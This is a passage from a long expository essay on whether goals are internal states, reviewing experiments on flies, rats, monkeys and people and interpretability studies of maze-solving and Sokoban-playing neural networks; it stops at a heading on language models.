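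The main objection to calling this a goal is that FC2 activity may show where a fly is trying to go without showing why. A fly escaping from heat and a fly looking for food could have their bumps of FC2 activity in the same place. Weisman and colleagues don't know what motivates their flies to walk long distances. Flies fed on a timer walked much like flies that had to walk for their food, so earning food can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect that a lack of protein or company might play a part. Siliciano and colleagues think the smell is a guide to its source rather than the ultimate goal.

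A direction also specifies less than a destination does. Ants and bees can wander far from their nests and return efficiently through nearly featureless surroundings, and biologists think they do this by tracking both distance and direction. If so, an ant's heading for home comes from information about where the nest is. The flies following a smell seem to have stored only a direction, since they did not go back to where they had left the strip, and they kept going when the strip had moved. Mussells Pires and colleagues suspect that the same circuit also steers insects towards particular places. Even if it does, the steering cells might receive only a direction, and the information about the place might be stored elsewhere.

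The same could be true of Perdeck's young starlings. If a starling's brain has something like FC2 neurons, the bird could represent southwest as the direction to fly without representing the winter quarters that lie there. Its goal would then be an internal state, but the goal would be to fly southwest, whereas most people would say the bird was trying to reach its winter quarters.

Researchers could test whether a fly's direction depends on what it wants by letting it learn the way back to the vinegar and then feeding it until the smell no longer attracted it. If the FC2 bump still swung towards the edge of the strip, the fly might be returning out of habit rather than to find food.

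## A rat whose reward has lost its value

Feeding a fly until a smell no longer attracts it would be a form of outcome devaluation, a test that psychologists have used with rats since the 1970s. In the usual version, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter takes the lever away, makes the food unpleasant, and later returns the lever, but pressing it no longer delivers food. A rat that presses to get the food now has less reason to press, whereas a rat that presses out of habit should carry on as before.

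### Pressing for pellets

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported the first success in 1981. Perez and Dickinson (2019) describe the experiment in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*. Hungry rats pressed a lever for either sugar pellets or grain pellets, and received the other kind free, whatever they did. Adams and Dickinson then removed the lever and made the rats feel sick after eating one of the two kinds, until they refused to eat it. For some rats this was the kind they had worked for, and for the rest it was the free kind. All the rats had therefore felt sick and learned to refuse one food, but when the lever came back, those that refused the kind they had worked for pressed it less than the others did.

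In this research, a habit is a link between a situation and a response. Food that follows the response strengthens the link, but the link contains no information about the food. The rats felt sick when there was no lever to press, so the sickness could not have weakened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it. A rat with only a habit should have pressed as much as before until it earned a pellet and found it disgusting. Experimenters deliver no pellets during the test so that the rat cannot learn from them to press less.

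The rats had learned separately that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are disgusting, and they seem to have combined the two. Pressing had never made them sick. There were no pellets in the test, so whatever guided the rats stood for something absent, and it was specific enough to distinguish sugar from grain. This is better evidence than the mouse or fly results that an animal combines a goal with what it knows. But it doesn't show that the animal can select new means, because the rats only did less of something they already did.

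A 1996 experiment from Dickinson's laboratory makes it unlikely that the rats stayed away from the lever merely because it reminded them of the pellets. Rats learned to push a pole left for one food and right for another. After one food had lost its value, they pushed less in the direction that used to earn it. An aversion to the pole would have reduced pushing in both directions.

The rats in the 1981 experiment didn't stop pressing altogether, and Dickinson suspected that the remaining presses were habitual. Perez and Dickinson later modeled the rate of pressing as the combined output of a goal-directed system and a habit system. If they are right, there may be no simple answer to whether a particular rat is pressing for food, because some of its presses depend on that goal and it would make others without it.

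### When pressing becomes a habit

Several attempts at devaluation had failed before 1981, and Perez and Dickinson think this was because of how the rats earned their food. In the earlier experiments, a new pellet became available only after a certain average time, rather as a flower slowly refills with nectar, and the next press collected it. In the successful experiment, every press had the same chance of producing a pellet. Psychologists call these arrangements interval and ratio schedules. If a rat presses *B* times a minute, the number of pellets it earns per minute, *Y*, is roughly

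$$Y_{\text{ratio}}=nB\qquad\qquad Y_{\text{interval}}=\frac{B}{tB+a}$$

Here *n* is the chance that a press produces a pellet, *t* is the average wait in minutes, and *a* depends on the animal's pattern of pressing. Suppose that *n* is 0.1 and that *t* and *a* are both 1. On the ratio schedule, a rat that goes from 10 to 20 presses a minute will go from one pellet a minute to two. On the interval schedule, it will only go from 0.91 to 0.95, so it gets little evidence that pressing makes a difference. Perez and Dickinson propose that a rat remembers how much it pressed and how many pellets it got in each of the last few stretches of time, and that the stronger the correlation between the two, the better it learns that pressing produces pellets.

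In 1983 Dickinson's team compared the two schedules, keeping the chance that a press would produce a pellet equal on both. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats on the ratio schedule. The result was the same when the team matched pellets per minute instead.

The amount of training seems to matter too. In 1982, Adams found that devaluation reduced pressing in rats that had pressed for food 100 times, but not in rats that had done so 500 times. Perez and Dickinson's model can explain this. In the model, a practised rat presses at a steady rate, so its recent memory contains too little variation for it to detect the correlation between pressing and pellets.

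If so, two rats could press the same lever for the same pellets while only one of them is guided by a representation of the pellets. Their behavior differs only once the pellets lose their value, but the obvious explanation is that the extra training had already changed something inside one of the rats.

But the evidence for habits is less solid than textbooks suggest. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found that rats could remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Perez and Dickinson describe an experiment in which rats trained on an interval schedule lost this sensitivity if they had learned with only one lever, but kept it if they had learned to press two levers for two different foods, even when only one lever was present in the test. Results from people also conflict. A 2009 experiment found that long training made people insensitive to devaluation, but in 2018 Sanne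 de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which long training failed to produce habits.

Part of the difficulty is that researchers usually identify a habit by finding that devaluing the reward doesn't reduce a rat's pressing. But the rat may also keep pressing because the devaluation didn't work properly.

### Does the rat want the pellets?

Dickinson has two criteria for goal-directed action. The action must depend on the current value of its outcome, which is what devaluation tests, and it must depend on the causal link between the action and the outcome. To test whether it depends on the causal link, an experimenter can start giving the rat free pellets. A common measure of the link is

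$$\Delta P=P(\text{pellet}\mid\text{press})-P(\text{pellet}\mid\text{no press})$$

If one press in ten produces a pellet and pellets never come otherwise, Δ*P* is 0.1. If a pellet becomes just as likely when the rat doesn't press, Δ*P* falls to zero, although a tenth of its presses are still followed by pellets. Rats press less when this happens, which would be surprising if each pellet that followed a press simply strengthened the habit of pressing.

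In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson argued that we should explain an animal's action by a belief and a desire only if experiments show that the action meets a criterion for each. The rat would believe that pressing causes access to pellets and would desire pellets, and neither state alone would give it a reason to press. If experimenters can change either one separately, and the rat's pressing changes in the way that makes sense each time, then its pressing seems to depend on what these states are about. Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo (2014), in *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, set similar requirements. They think goal-directed choice depends on many brain areas working together, so they don't expect to find a single "goal nucleus".

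Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails the causal criterion badly. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that learned that a small visual signal came before food and started pecking at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. It gradually stopped pecking, because the signal no longer came before food. Once it stopped, the food returned and the pigeon started pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had been pecking because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food *without* pecking should have discouraged it from pecking.

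The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that no single experiment can refute a claim about an animal's beliefs, because one can always revise some background assumption. They also thought that Heyes and Dickinson's methods took too little account of how animals evolved and live in the wild. Heyes and Dickinson accept the point about single experiments, and say they never assumed otherwise. They worry more that people attribute desires too readily. People see desires in cats and dogs, and could see them in a sunflower turning towards the light, so a realist must be able to say when such an explanation would be wrong. Evolution has made much behaviour look rational in the conditions an animal normally meets. To find out whether the animal's own psychology is rational, experimenters therefore have to create abnormal conditions, such as one where a signal leads to food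 only if the pigeon ignores it.

This is a good reason to want a strict test, but failing the test doesn't prove that an animal has no goals. *Intentionality* (Allen, 1995) compares defining mental states to defining gold. Chemists would have gone wrong if they had defined gold by its colour and hardness before they understood atoms, and Allen thinks researchers would make a similar mistake if they settled what counts as a mental state before comparing many kinds of animal. On this view, Dickinson's criteria help researchers find clear cases to start from.

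The causal criterion in particular may be too demanding, as Okasha also thinks. Carruthers, in *On being Simple Minded*, argues that even ants and bees have minds. If a bee wants nectar and has the information that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive, it can combine the two by flying north, without knowing that flying causes anything. Calvo Garzón, in *On the Cognitive Architecture of Insects and Other Information-Processing Systems*, objects that by the same reasoning plants would have minds too. The criterion of value may help to tell the cases apart, because a bee that wants nectar should lose interest in the place if nectar loses its value.

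There is some evidence of this kind from insects. In 2006 Bertram Gerber and Thomas Hendel trained fruit fly larvae to associate an odour with sugar. The larvae later approached the odour when there was no sugar present, but not when they were already on sugar at least as concentrated as the training sugar. They seem to have compared the sugar they expected to find at the odour with the sugar they already had. But the larvae were approaching a signal, so this doesn't show that they knew what their own actions would bring.

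### A value that the rat has to learn

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food while hungry often presses just as much when it is full. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, by Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, reports that reducing rats' hunger had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had previously eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. Similarly, rats that learned to press for a new food while full did not press more when hungry unless they had tasted that food while hungry. Thirst made rats press more for sugar solution than for dry pellets only if they had previously had both while thirsty. Psychologists call this incentive learning.

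Something similar can happen with sickness. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews experiments in which rats became ill once after drinking sugar solution. The rats pressed a lever for the solution less often only if they had tasted it again since the illness, as if they had to discover that it was now disgusting. But Rescorla found that rats pressed less even without tasting it again. Balleine and colleagues noticed that their own earlier rats had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the reward. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel, so the lever press was closer to the reward. Perhaps the lever press depended on a second taste only when it was further from the reward.

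They tested this by making 16 thirsty rats perform two actions in order, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain, to get sugar solution. Half the rats received an injection immediately afterwards that made them ill, and the other half received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In training, both groups had performed each action between 5.5 and 6.9 times a minute. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats injected immediately performed the last action less often than the others did, but the first action just as often. In a second experiment, all the rats were injected immediately, and half of them tasted the sugar again before the test. Tasting it again made them perform the first action less often but did not affect the last.

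For actions some way from the reward, then, the value of the outcome seems to be a memory of how good it was when the rat last had it in a given bodily state. The body's present need doesn't set this value directly. A full rat may therefore press for pellets it would no longer enjoy, because its stored value is out of date. Shea thinks representations can explain this kind of mistake, so the mistake is evidence for a goal representation. It also suggests that the rat's goal is more than its drive, because the rat keeps pressing after the drive has changed.

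### Salt that had always tasted disgusting

In an experiment that Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published in 2013, rats responded to a new bodily need without any such learning. Whenever one lever appeared, the rats received a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth, and whenever another appeared, they received sugar solution, whether or not they pressed the lever. The rats approached the sugar lever and shrank from the salt lever. Robinson and Berridge then used drugs to make the rats crave sodium for the first time in their lives. The next time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, before they had tasted any salt in their new state.

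These rats can't have been relying on a stored value, because the salt had been disgusting every time they tasted it. Their brains must have worked out a new value on the spot from what the lever signalled and what the body now needed. This fits the account in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, in which signals and actions motivate animals in different ways. A signal's pull depends on how relevant the associated outcome is to the animal's present state, even if the animal has never experienced the outcome in that state. But the animal has to learn the value of an action's outcome.

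The rats that craved salt are weaker evidence for a goal than the ones that had to taste their food again, even though they seem cleverer. Nibbling the lever did not produce salt, and a rat might be attracted to anything that reminded it of salt without representing salt as an outcome to bring about.

In older experiments, the lever did deliver salt. In 1968 Edward Krieckhaus and George Wolf let thirsty rats press a lever for salty water or other liquids. When the rats later lacked sodium, those that had earned salty water pressed more than the others, although the lever no longer delivered anything. They appeared to be using knowledge that they had never needed for this purpose, which is what Papineau's tree-shaking primate can't do. But in the 1980s Dickinson and a colleague found that it made little difference whether the rats had earned the salt by pressing or received it free in the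 same box. The box may simply have reminded them of salt and made them more active.

### Planning and stored predictions

A rat can also pass the devaluation test without thinking ahead step by step. Suppose that it stores, for each action *a*, the amount of each outcome *o* that usually follows, *M*(*a*, *o*). It also keeps a separate record of how much each outcome is worth, *w*(*o*). The value of an action is then

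$$V(a)=\sum_o M(a,o)\,w(o)$$

If a rat has stored the prediction that a press brings 0.1 pellets on average, and a pellet is worth 10, pressing is worth 1. If sickness changes the value of a pellet to −5, pressing is immediately worth −0.5 and the rat should stop. AI researchers call this kind of stored prediction, which is kept separate from the value of the outcome, a successor representation. A habit that stored only the number 1 for pressing would not change when the pellet lost its value.

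To tell such a rat from one that plans, an experimenter could change what the lever delivers. Suppose pressing the lever opens a drawer of pellets, and the rat finds out, while the lever is absent, that the drawer now contains cheese. A planning rat could work out that pressing will bring cheese, while a rat with only a stored prediction would expect pellets until it pressed the lever again or updated its predictions some other way.

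Even behaviour that looks much more like planning may have a simpler explanation. *What can associative learning do for planning?* uses a model in which animals learn the value of each situation from experience. In simulations, the model reproduces the main patterns from experiments in which orangutans, bonobos and ravens appeared to plan for the future.

Even a rat that multiplied stored predictions by current values would have an internal state that stood for pellets and helped control its pressing. It would therefore have a goal, though it would be bad at working out new ways to reach it. Verschure and colleagues doubt that looking ahead and relying on past values are strictly separate, since both require the animal to have learned some model of its situation.

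### Combining a goal with new knowledge

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call the ability of goals to combine with knowledge of the world "perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behavior". In one of their examples, someone training for a marathon wants to avoid injury, learns that regular stretching helps, and starts to stretch. Neither the goal nor the fact would have led to stretching on its own. A habit of running every morning couldn't combine with the new fact in this way, because it contains nothing about injury.

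Abel and Ho count devaluation experiments as tests of this ability. In their own example, a rat stops going to a place in a maze after the water there has moved. Strictly speaking, this tests what the rat knows about the water rather than how much it wants it, but the same reasoning applies to devaluation. A change in one piece of information should change all the behaviours that depended on it, without the animal having to relearn each one.

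Goals can also combine with each other, which Abel and Ho illustrate with a rat and three cheeses. The rat might want a big cheese and a small blue one, which we can call goal A, or the same big cheese and a small pink one, goal B. Each goal has its own best route. If the blue cheese lies off to one side and the pink one off to the other, a rat that averaged the two routes might walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. A rat that first combined the goals would want all three cheeses, and could then work out a route that collected them. In symbols,

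$$\pi_A^*\oplus\pi_B^*\neq\pi_{A\oplus B}^*$$

where *π*\* is the best behaviour for a goal and ⊕ means combining two things. Combining the best behaviours is not the same as finding the best behaviour for the combined goal.

A system that stores only behaviours can only combine behaviours. If a rat took a sensible new route to all three cheeses on its first attempt, this would suggest that it represented the cheeses separately from the routes it had learned. But instead of averaging its learned routes, a rat might run all of one and then all of the other, and get every cheese without combining its goals. This is a thought experiment. To run it, an experimenter would have to arrange the maze so that running both routes took much longer than the best route, and see which the rat chose.

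Abel and Ho also distinguish what a goal means from how an agent represents it. They suggest that a goal's meaning is how it ranks possible ways of behaving. The goals of eating out less and cooking at home more differ in form, but they may rank a person's options in nearly the same way. If an agent represents its goal by giving every outcome a number, doubling all the numbers leaves the ranking unchanged. So devaluation can show that a rat re-ranks its options when a food loses its value, but many internal representations could produce the same ranking.

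For Abel and Ho, the form of a goal also matters, because it affects how easily an agent can use the goal. "Cook at home more" is easier to start planning from than "eat out less", because the first brings a particular dish to mind and the second brings to mind all the restaurants to avoid. An instrumentalist might welcome the idea of a goal as a ranking of behaviours, since an observer could seemingly write down the ranking without looking inside the animal, but two animals with identical rankings could still differ in how quickly they found a new way to get what they wanted.

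## Monkeys and people switching tasks

A rat that stops pressing a lever for pellets it no longer likes seems to have been pressing to get them, but the experiment doesn't show what in its brain represented the pellets. Researchers did record brain activity in hungry and thirsty mice, but water was always on the left, so wanting water coincided with preparing to lick left. In experiments with monkeys, researchers have separated an outcome from the movement that produces it.

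### A cursor in a maze

Hajime Mushiake, Jun Tanji and colleagues taught monkeys to steer a cursor through an on-screen maze, and recorded from single cells in the lateral prefrontal cortex, an area near the front of the brain that is important for planning. *Increased Firing Irregularity as an Emergent Property of Neural-State Transition* (Sakamoto, Katori and colleagues, 2013) describes the task. A cursor appeared in the middle of the maze, and then a red square showed the final goal for one second. After the square disappeared, the monkey had to wait about two seconds. On some trials, one or two of the paths became blocked during the wait. When the cursor changed colour, the monkey moved it one position at a time, usually reaching the goal in three moves, and received a reward.

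The monkey controlled the cursor by twisting either forearm inwards or outwards, which gave four movements, one for each direction. After every 48 trials, the researchers changed which movement produced which direction, using three arrangements. A cell that was active whenever the cursor was about to go up, regardless of the arrangement, therefore wasn't signalling a particular twist of the arm. Blocked paths could force the monkey to set off in a different direction towards the same square, which separated the final goal from the first step.

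Saito, Mushiake, Tanji and colleagues reported two kinds of cell in *Representation of Immediate and Final Behavioral Goals in the Monkey Prefrontal Cortex* (2005). During the wait, one kind followed the final goal, and the other followed the "immediate goal", the first position the monkey was about to move the cursor to. Neither followed the arm movement. Of the 887 cells in Sakamoto and colleagues' later analysis, 259 (29%) followed only the final goal, and 148 (17%) followed the final goal at first and then the immediate goal. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues, 2026) reports that cells in the primary motor cortex, which helps to control the muscles, mainly followed the arm movements.

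The monkey's brain therefore has signals for what will happen on the screen that are separate from its signals for the arm. It is less clear that the final-goal cells represent a goal. They might only record where the red square had been, which would be a descriptive memory, and Sakamoto and colleagues link these cells to spatial working memory. The signal for the immediate goal is harder to explain as a memory, because nothing on the screen marked that position and the monkey had to work it out from the final goal and the open paths.

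If the brain uses it, this signal nearly meets Ward's requirement for a directive representation, since it helps produce the same result through different arm movements. But the monkeys had practised all three arrangements, so the experiment doesn't show that they could find a completely new way to produce that result.

### From the goal to the next step

One of the cells that changed its role fired most when the final goal was at the top right. Later in the wait, it fired most when the monkey was going to move the cursor up first. The monkey was waiting the whole time, so someone watching it would not have seen the switch.

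Katori, Sakamoto and colleagues (2011), in *Representational Switching by Dynamical Reorganization of Attractor Structure in a Network Model*, propose a mechanism for this change. Their simplified network has two possible goals, two possible actions and four groups of cells. Each group takes part in representing one goal and one action:

| What the network represents | Active groups |
|---|---|
| Goal 1 | A and B |
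| Goal 2 | C and D |
| Action 1 | A and D |
| Action 2 | B and C |

At first, the strongest connections are between A and B and between C and D. A signal for goal 1 switches on A and B, which keep each other active after the signal ends. Inhibitory cells prevent all four groups from being active together. Each pair is therefore an attractor.

But some connections weaken with use, because a cell's supply of chemical transmitter runs down. In a standard description of this process, the remaining fraction of the supply, *x*, changes at the rate

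$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{1-x}{\tau}-u\,r\,x$$

where *τ* is the recovery time, *r* is the number of times the cell fires per second, and *u* is the fraction of the remaining supply that each firing uses. The supply settles where the two terms on the right are equal, at *x* = 1/(1 + *uτr*). If the recovery time is one second and each firing uses 5%, a cell that fires 20 times a second will end up with half its full supply.

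The connections between A and B weaken in this way, while those from A to D and from B to C grow stronger with use. After about a second, A and B can no longer keep each other active, and the network settles into one of the action pairs. In the model of the thirsty mouse, noise pushed a ball from one valley to another, but here the valleys for the goals disappear and valleys for the actions replace them. When Katori and colleagues kept the connection strengths fixed, the network stayed in its goal state.

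Katori and colleagues argue that the change in real monkeys needs no outside trigger, because it comes before the signal to move. That may be true, but on some trials the blocked paths appeared partway through the wait, which could have prompted the change.

A bigger limitation is that the model doesn't explain how a monkey finds its way to the goal. In the basic version, goal 1 leads to either action with equal probability. Stronger connections within one action pair make that action more likely, but the model doesn't explain how the connections came to favour the right action in each maze. The network also doesn't retain the goal, because A and D can become active after either goal. A monkey needs to remember its goal for the second and third moves, so other cells must retain it. The final-goal cells are an obvious candidate.

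Systems often fluctuate more before they tip from one stable state to another. Sakamoto and colleagues looked for this by measuring how irregular the gaps between a cell's firings were. In the cells that changed roles, irregularity rose before the change and fell afterwards, as the attractor model predicts. But it also rose and stayed high in the final-goal cells, which never changed roles, so high irregularity isn't a reliable sign that a switch is coming. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that the final-goal cells also stay close to a tipping point, so that the brain can update its plans easily.

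Donnarumma and colleagues model the same task without that switch. In their network, separate groups of cells represent the first, second and third moves, and the whole plan is active at once. Given the cursor's position and the goal, the groups repeatedly adjust to one another until they settle on the most likely path from the cursor to the goal. A blocked path near the goal can therefore change the first move. This fits an earlier finding that some prefrontal cells fire most for a particular direction at a particular step, such as left on the second move. The model also explains how a goal selects a route, which the attractor model does not. However, each planning cell in the network keeps the same role, so the model alone doesn't explain the 148 cells that changed theirs.

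### Bats, mice and the way to a goal

In 2017 Ayelet Sarel, Nachum Ulanovsky and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus of flying bats and found cells that responded to the direction of the bat's goal. Many of these cells still responded when the bat couldn't see the goal. Other cells responded to the distance to the goal. A direction and a distance together specify a place, whereas the fly's goal signal may specify only a direction.

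Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues reported a different kind of signal in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure* (2024). They taught mice to visit a series of reward sites in a repeating order, and changed the sites from task to task. Most recorded cells in the medial frontal cortex fired at a certain stage of the journey to the next site. For instance, a cell might fire halfway there, whether the site was near or far. Such a cell fails the test of specificity by itself, because its firing shows how far the mouse has got but not where it is going. Some cells also fired at a fixed stage after the mouse had visited a particular place, and together these could keep track of the steps to come.

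### Does the brain use these signals?

Decoding a monkey's goal from its prefrontal cells doesn't show that those cells control its movements, even if the signal comes before the action. In *Determining Monkey Free Choice Long before the Choice Is Made* (2016), Marcos and Genovesio describe a task in which monkeys sometimes had to give up their previous target and choose freely between two others. Activity in certain prefrontal cells predicted the choice before the stimulus appeared. The best predictors were cells that later took part in both the decision and the movement, while cells involved only in the movement did not predict it. The signal is therefore less likely to have been just early preparation of a movement, but it could still be a by-product of whatever biased the choice.

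The monkeys' behaviour shows that they use *some* memory of the goal. *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque* describes a simpler, two-move maze in which monkeys seldom chose a blocked position and, when two positions were open, usually chose the one that led to the goal. But their choices don't show which cells held the memory.

Brain damage provides more direct evidence. Ryou and Wilson, in *Making your next move*, note that prefrontal damage disrupts people's ability to plan everyday activities. Verschure and colleagues cite lesion studies that link the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, to adjusting when the rewarded and unrewarded choices are swapped. Other lesion studies link the medial prefrontal cortex to learning which actions produce which outcomes. These regions matter for goal-directed behaviour, but damage affects everything a region does. A person might plan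 badly because they can't pay attention or keep track of steps, even if their representation of the goal is intact.

A brief disturbance at the right moment is easier to interpret. Raunak Basu and colleagues recorded from hundreds of cells in a rat's orbitofrontal cortex during a task in which the rat had to run to a distant reward site that kept changing, according to the Max Planck Society's *The goal in mind*. Their paper *The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals* (2021) reported that the cells' activity indicated where the rat would go before it set off, even when it was about to go to the wrong site. Briefly disturbing the activity at the start of a run led to errors.

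The rat experiment is the best evidence here that a mammal uses a signal for a distant goal. The signal can be wrong, and its errors help explain why the rat goes astray, which is the kind of explanation Shea thinks representations should provide. The laser experiment on flies is stronger in one respect, because it gave the fly a new direction instead of only disrupting the one it had. A comparable result for the monkeys would be that shifting the prefrontal cells from one goal's pattern to another's sends the cursor to the second goal under all three arm arrangements.

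### People changing colours

*A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reviews a study in which people had to reach either of two equally distant targets on a grid as quickly as possible. Once they had planned a route, an apparently random disruption moved them closer to the other target. Switching would have been quicker, but most people kept to their original choice. Someone in the same place who had first chosen the other target would presumably have headed for that one instead, so where people went depended on their earlier choice as well as on where they and the targets were.

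Senftleben, Frisch and colleagues (2025) asked in *Continuous goal representations* whether the similarity of two goals affects switching between them. Many models of mental control treat each goal as a separate unit that is either on or off. If that is right, switching from red to orange should be as hard as switching from red to yellow. If each goal is instead activity spread across many cells, and red also partly activates the cells for orange, switching from red to orange should be easier than switching from red to yellow.

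On each trial, a coloured frame told people which colour to respond to. Two digits then appeared in different colours, and people had to indicate whether the digit in the cued colour was smaller or larger than 5. The colours stayed the same for seven to nine trials and then changed. In one condition, the new target colour was close to the old target colour or further away on a colour wheel. In the other, it was the new *distracting* colour that varied in this way. Senftleben and colleagues combined speed and accuracy into one score:

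$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{response time}}{\text{proportion correct}}$$

A person who takes 600 milliseconds on average and gets 96% right scores 625, and a lower score is better.

People did best when the target colour stayed the same, and worse the further it moved from the old one. When the old target colour became the distractor, they did particularly badly, and they improved as the distractor became less like the old target. Each of the three experiments found that distance had different effects in the two conditions:

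| People | Response | Distances tested | Size of the difference (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Key press | 0° to 90° in steps of 30° | 0.40 |
| 30 | Mouse movement | 0° to 60° in steps of 20° | 0.17 |
| 15, over four sessions | Key press | 0° to 60° in steps of 10° | 0.20 |

Partial η² is the share of the variation that an effect explains after the other effects are set aside. The results were more consistent for the target colour than for the distractor. In the third experiment, the distractor's similarity had no significant effect on its own, and the effect of colour distance faded over the last two sessions, perhaps because people had learned to ignore the old colour.

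This is more evidence for step 3 of the switching argument, that present input does not fix behaviour. People performed better or worse on the same cue and digits depending on which colour they had been responding to a few seconds earlier. The results also suggest that the internal states have more structure than a latch's. A latch's 0 is no more like one outcome than another, whereas the states for similar colours seem to interfere with each other less when people switch. Swapping the labels "orange" and "green" would break this match between the states and the colours, but rotating every label by the same amount around the colour wheel would preserve all the distances. Similarity alone therefore doesn't settle which colour a state stands for.

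Senftleben and colleagues acknowledge that the gradual effect might come from the way people process colours rather than from the goals themselves. A single all-or-nothing goal, "look for red", could boost every cell that responds to red, including some that also respond to orange. A colour to look for also may not be a goal in the sense of an outcome, since people wanted to answer correctly throughout and only the rule for doing so changed. No one can infer from these experiments whether someone's goal of watering a plant overlaps with the goal of having a drink, as Senftleben and colleagues suggest it might.

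### A goal as a set of criteria

Hommel thinks there may be no single goal that an animal or person has at a given moment, although all these studies look for one. In his theory, GOALIATH, when people act, their brains store the movement together with its perceived effects in an "event file". A file for picking up a cup might include the movement of the right hand, the feel of the cup and how quick and easy the action was. What we call a goal is a set of criteria, such as "cup", "quick" and "easy". Each criterion activates the files that match it, the files compete, and the best match controls what the person does.

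The criteria can come from unrelated sources, including bodily needs, lasting personal motives and instructions. In one of Hommel's examples, someone is hungry and wants company. Cooking a meal alone would satisfy only the first criterion and going to the cinema with friends only the second, so the person invites the friends to dinner, which satisfies both. An observer would say that the person's goal was to have a dinner party, but the person's brain need not have represented a dinner party until the criteria selected it.

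Hommel also thinks the competition continues after a decision. When people reach for one object, other possible targets still affect the path of their hand, and people who press the wrong key often correct themselves immediately. On this view, someone who gets distracted from a boring laboratory task hasn't necessarily lost control, because curiosity and the wish to be elsewhere were influencing the choice all along.

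This theory offers another explanation of switching, in which a goal is involved but need not change. If the criteria specify grasping a particular cup quickly and easily, a person may use the right hand every time. But if they specify only grasping *something*, several actions meet them equally well, and the person may do one and then another although the criteria haven't changed.

Hommel rejects the idea that a goal must be a single, unified state, but he doesn't reject goal representations. The criteria are internal codes for the effects of actions. They can be active before those effects exist, and they help determine which action occurs. Hommel compares them to the reference values in control theories such as William Powers's. Some criteria, such as "quick", describe how an action is done and would not count as goals on their own, but others, such as "edible" or "in company", describe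 part of an outcome. A realist can therefore accept the theory and say that "she wanted food and company" is true because of her internal states, while "she wanted a dinner party" may be partly the observer's summary.

It is still unclear whether the brain uses these codes. Imaging studies have found that brain areas that respond to faces become active before people make a movement that will bring up a picture of a face. Hommel notes that this activity could be a by-product that doesn't help cause the movement. The theory is also more convincing about choosing among familiar actions than about finding new ones, since an event file records something the person has already done. It isn't obvious how matching files to criteria would produce a new three-step route around a blocked path.

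Hommel suspects that arbitrary laboratory goals need extra support from the prefrontal cortex because no lasting need, such as hunger, lies behind them. The maze gave monkeys one such goal at a time, and the researchers recorded from the region that would have to maintain it. If Hommel is right, the monkey experiments may make goals look easier to pick out in the brain than they usually are. A monkey looking for food in a forest while watching its rivals might have no single signal that corresponded to what it was trying to do.

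## Artificial agents whose internal states can be read

Researchers can record from only a small fraction of the cells in a monkey's brain, and they don't know in detail how those cells are connected. In an artificial neural network they can read every connection and every activation, meaning the numbers the network computes on the way from input to output. They can also change any activation and run the network again in exactly the same situation. If goals can be internal states, they should be easiest to find in this kind of agent, though the hard part is working out what the numbers stand for.

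### One number out of 32,768

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that another team had trained to find cheese in simulated mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right-hand corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the corner. They examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. They could predict with 82% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, based on the cheese's distances from the corner and from the fork. Always guessing that the network would reach the cheese was 71% accurate.

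About halfway through, the network computes 128 grids of 16 × 16 activations. In 11 of these grids, high values marked the position of the cheese. When Mini and colleagues replaced the 11 grids with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. When the replacements came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, it changed in only 11%. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations was often enough to send the network to the matching part of the maze. Moving the real cheese steered the network better, so the network probably tracks cheese in other ways too.

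This resembles the laser experiment on flies, except that the 11 grids track where the cheese *is*, so a high value may be a description ("there is cheese here") rather than a goal. A person tricked into thinking the cheese had moved would also change course while still wanting the same thing. The edited network sometimes ignored the false location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese, which fits this reading. To show that they had changed a goal, researchers would have to make the network prefer the corner to the cheese while it still registered the cheese in the same place.

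The network also has no internal state that persists. The activations Mini and colleagues edited depend only on the maze and on where the agent and the cheese are, so on this evidence the network is a reactive system. It heads for the cheese in one maze and the corner in another because the mazes differ, so the first step of the switching argument fails.

### Plans for pushing boxes

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network carries information from one moment to the next. The researchers trained decoders to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Decoders that used the network's activations did far better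 than decoders that were given only the board.

The decoded pushes usually formed paths from boxes to targets. In one puzzle, the network began with a short route that was impossible, then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues could edit the network's activations to make the agent form and carry out plans the researchers had chosen.

These states are easier to interpret as directive than the cheese grids, because they concern what the agent will do rather than what is on the board. The network also works out new sequences of pushes for new boards, so it does well on the test of new means. However, the plans represent only means. The end in every puzzle was to put boxes on targets, so the network did not need any state that distinguishes this outcome from others.

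### A language model finds its way

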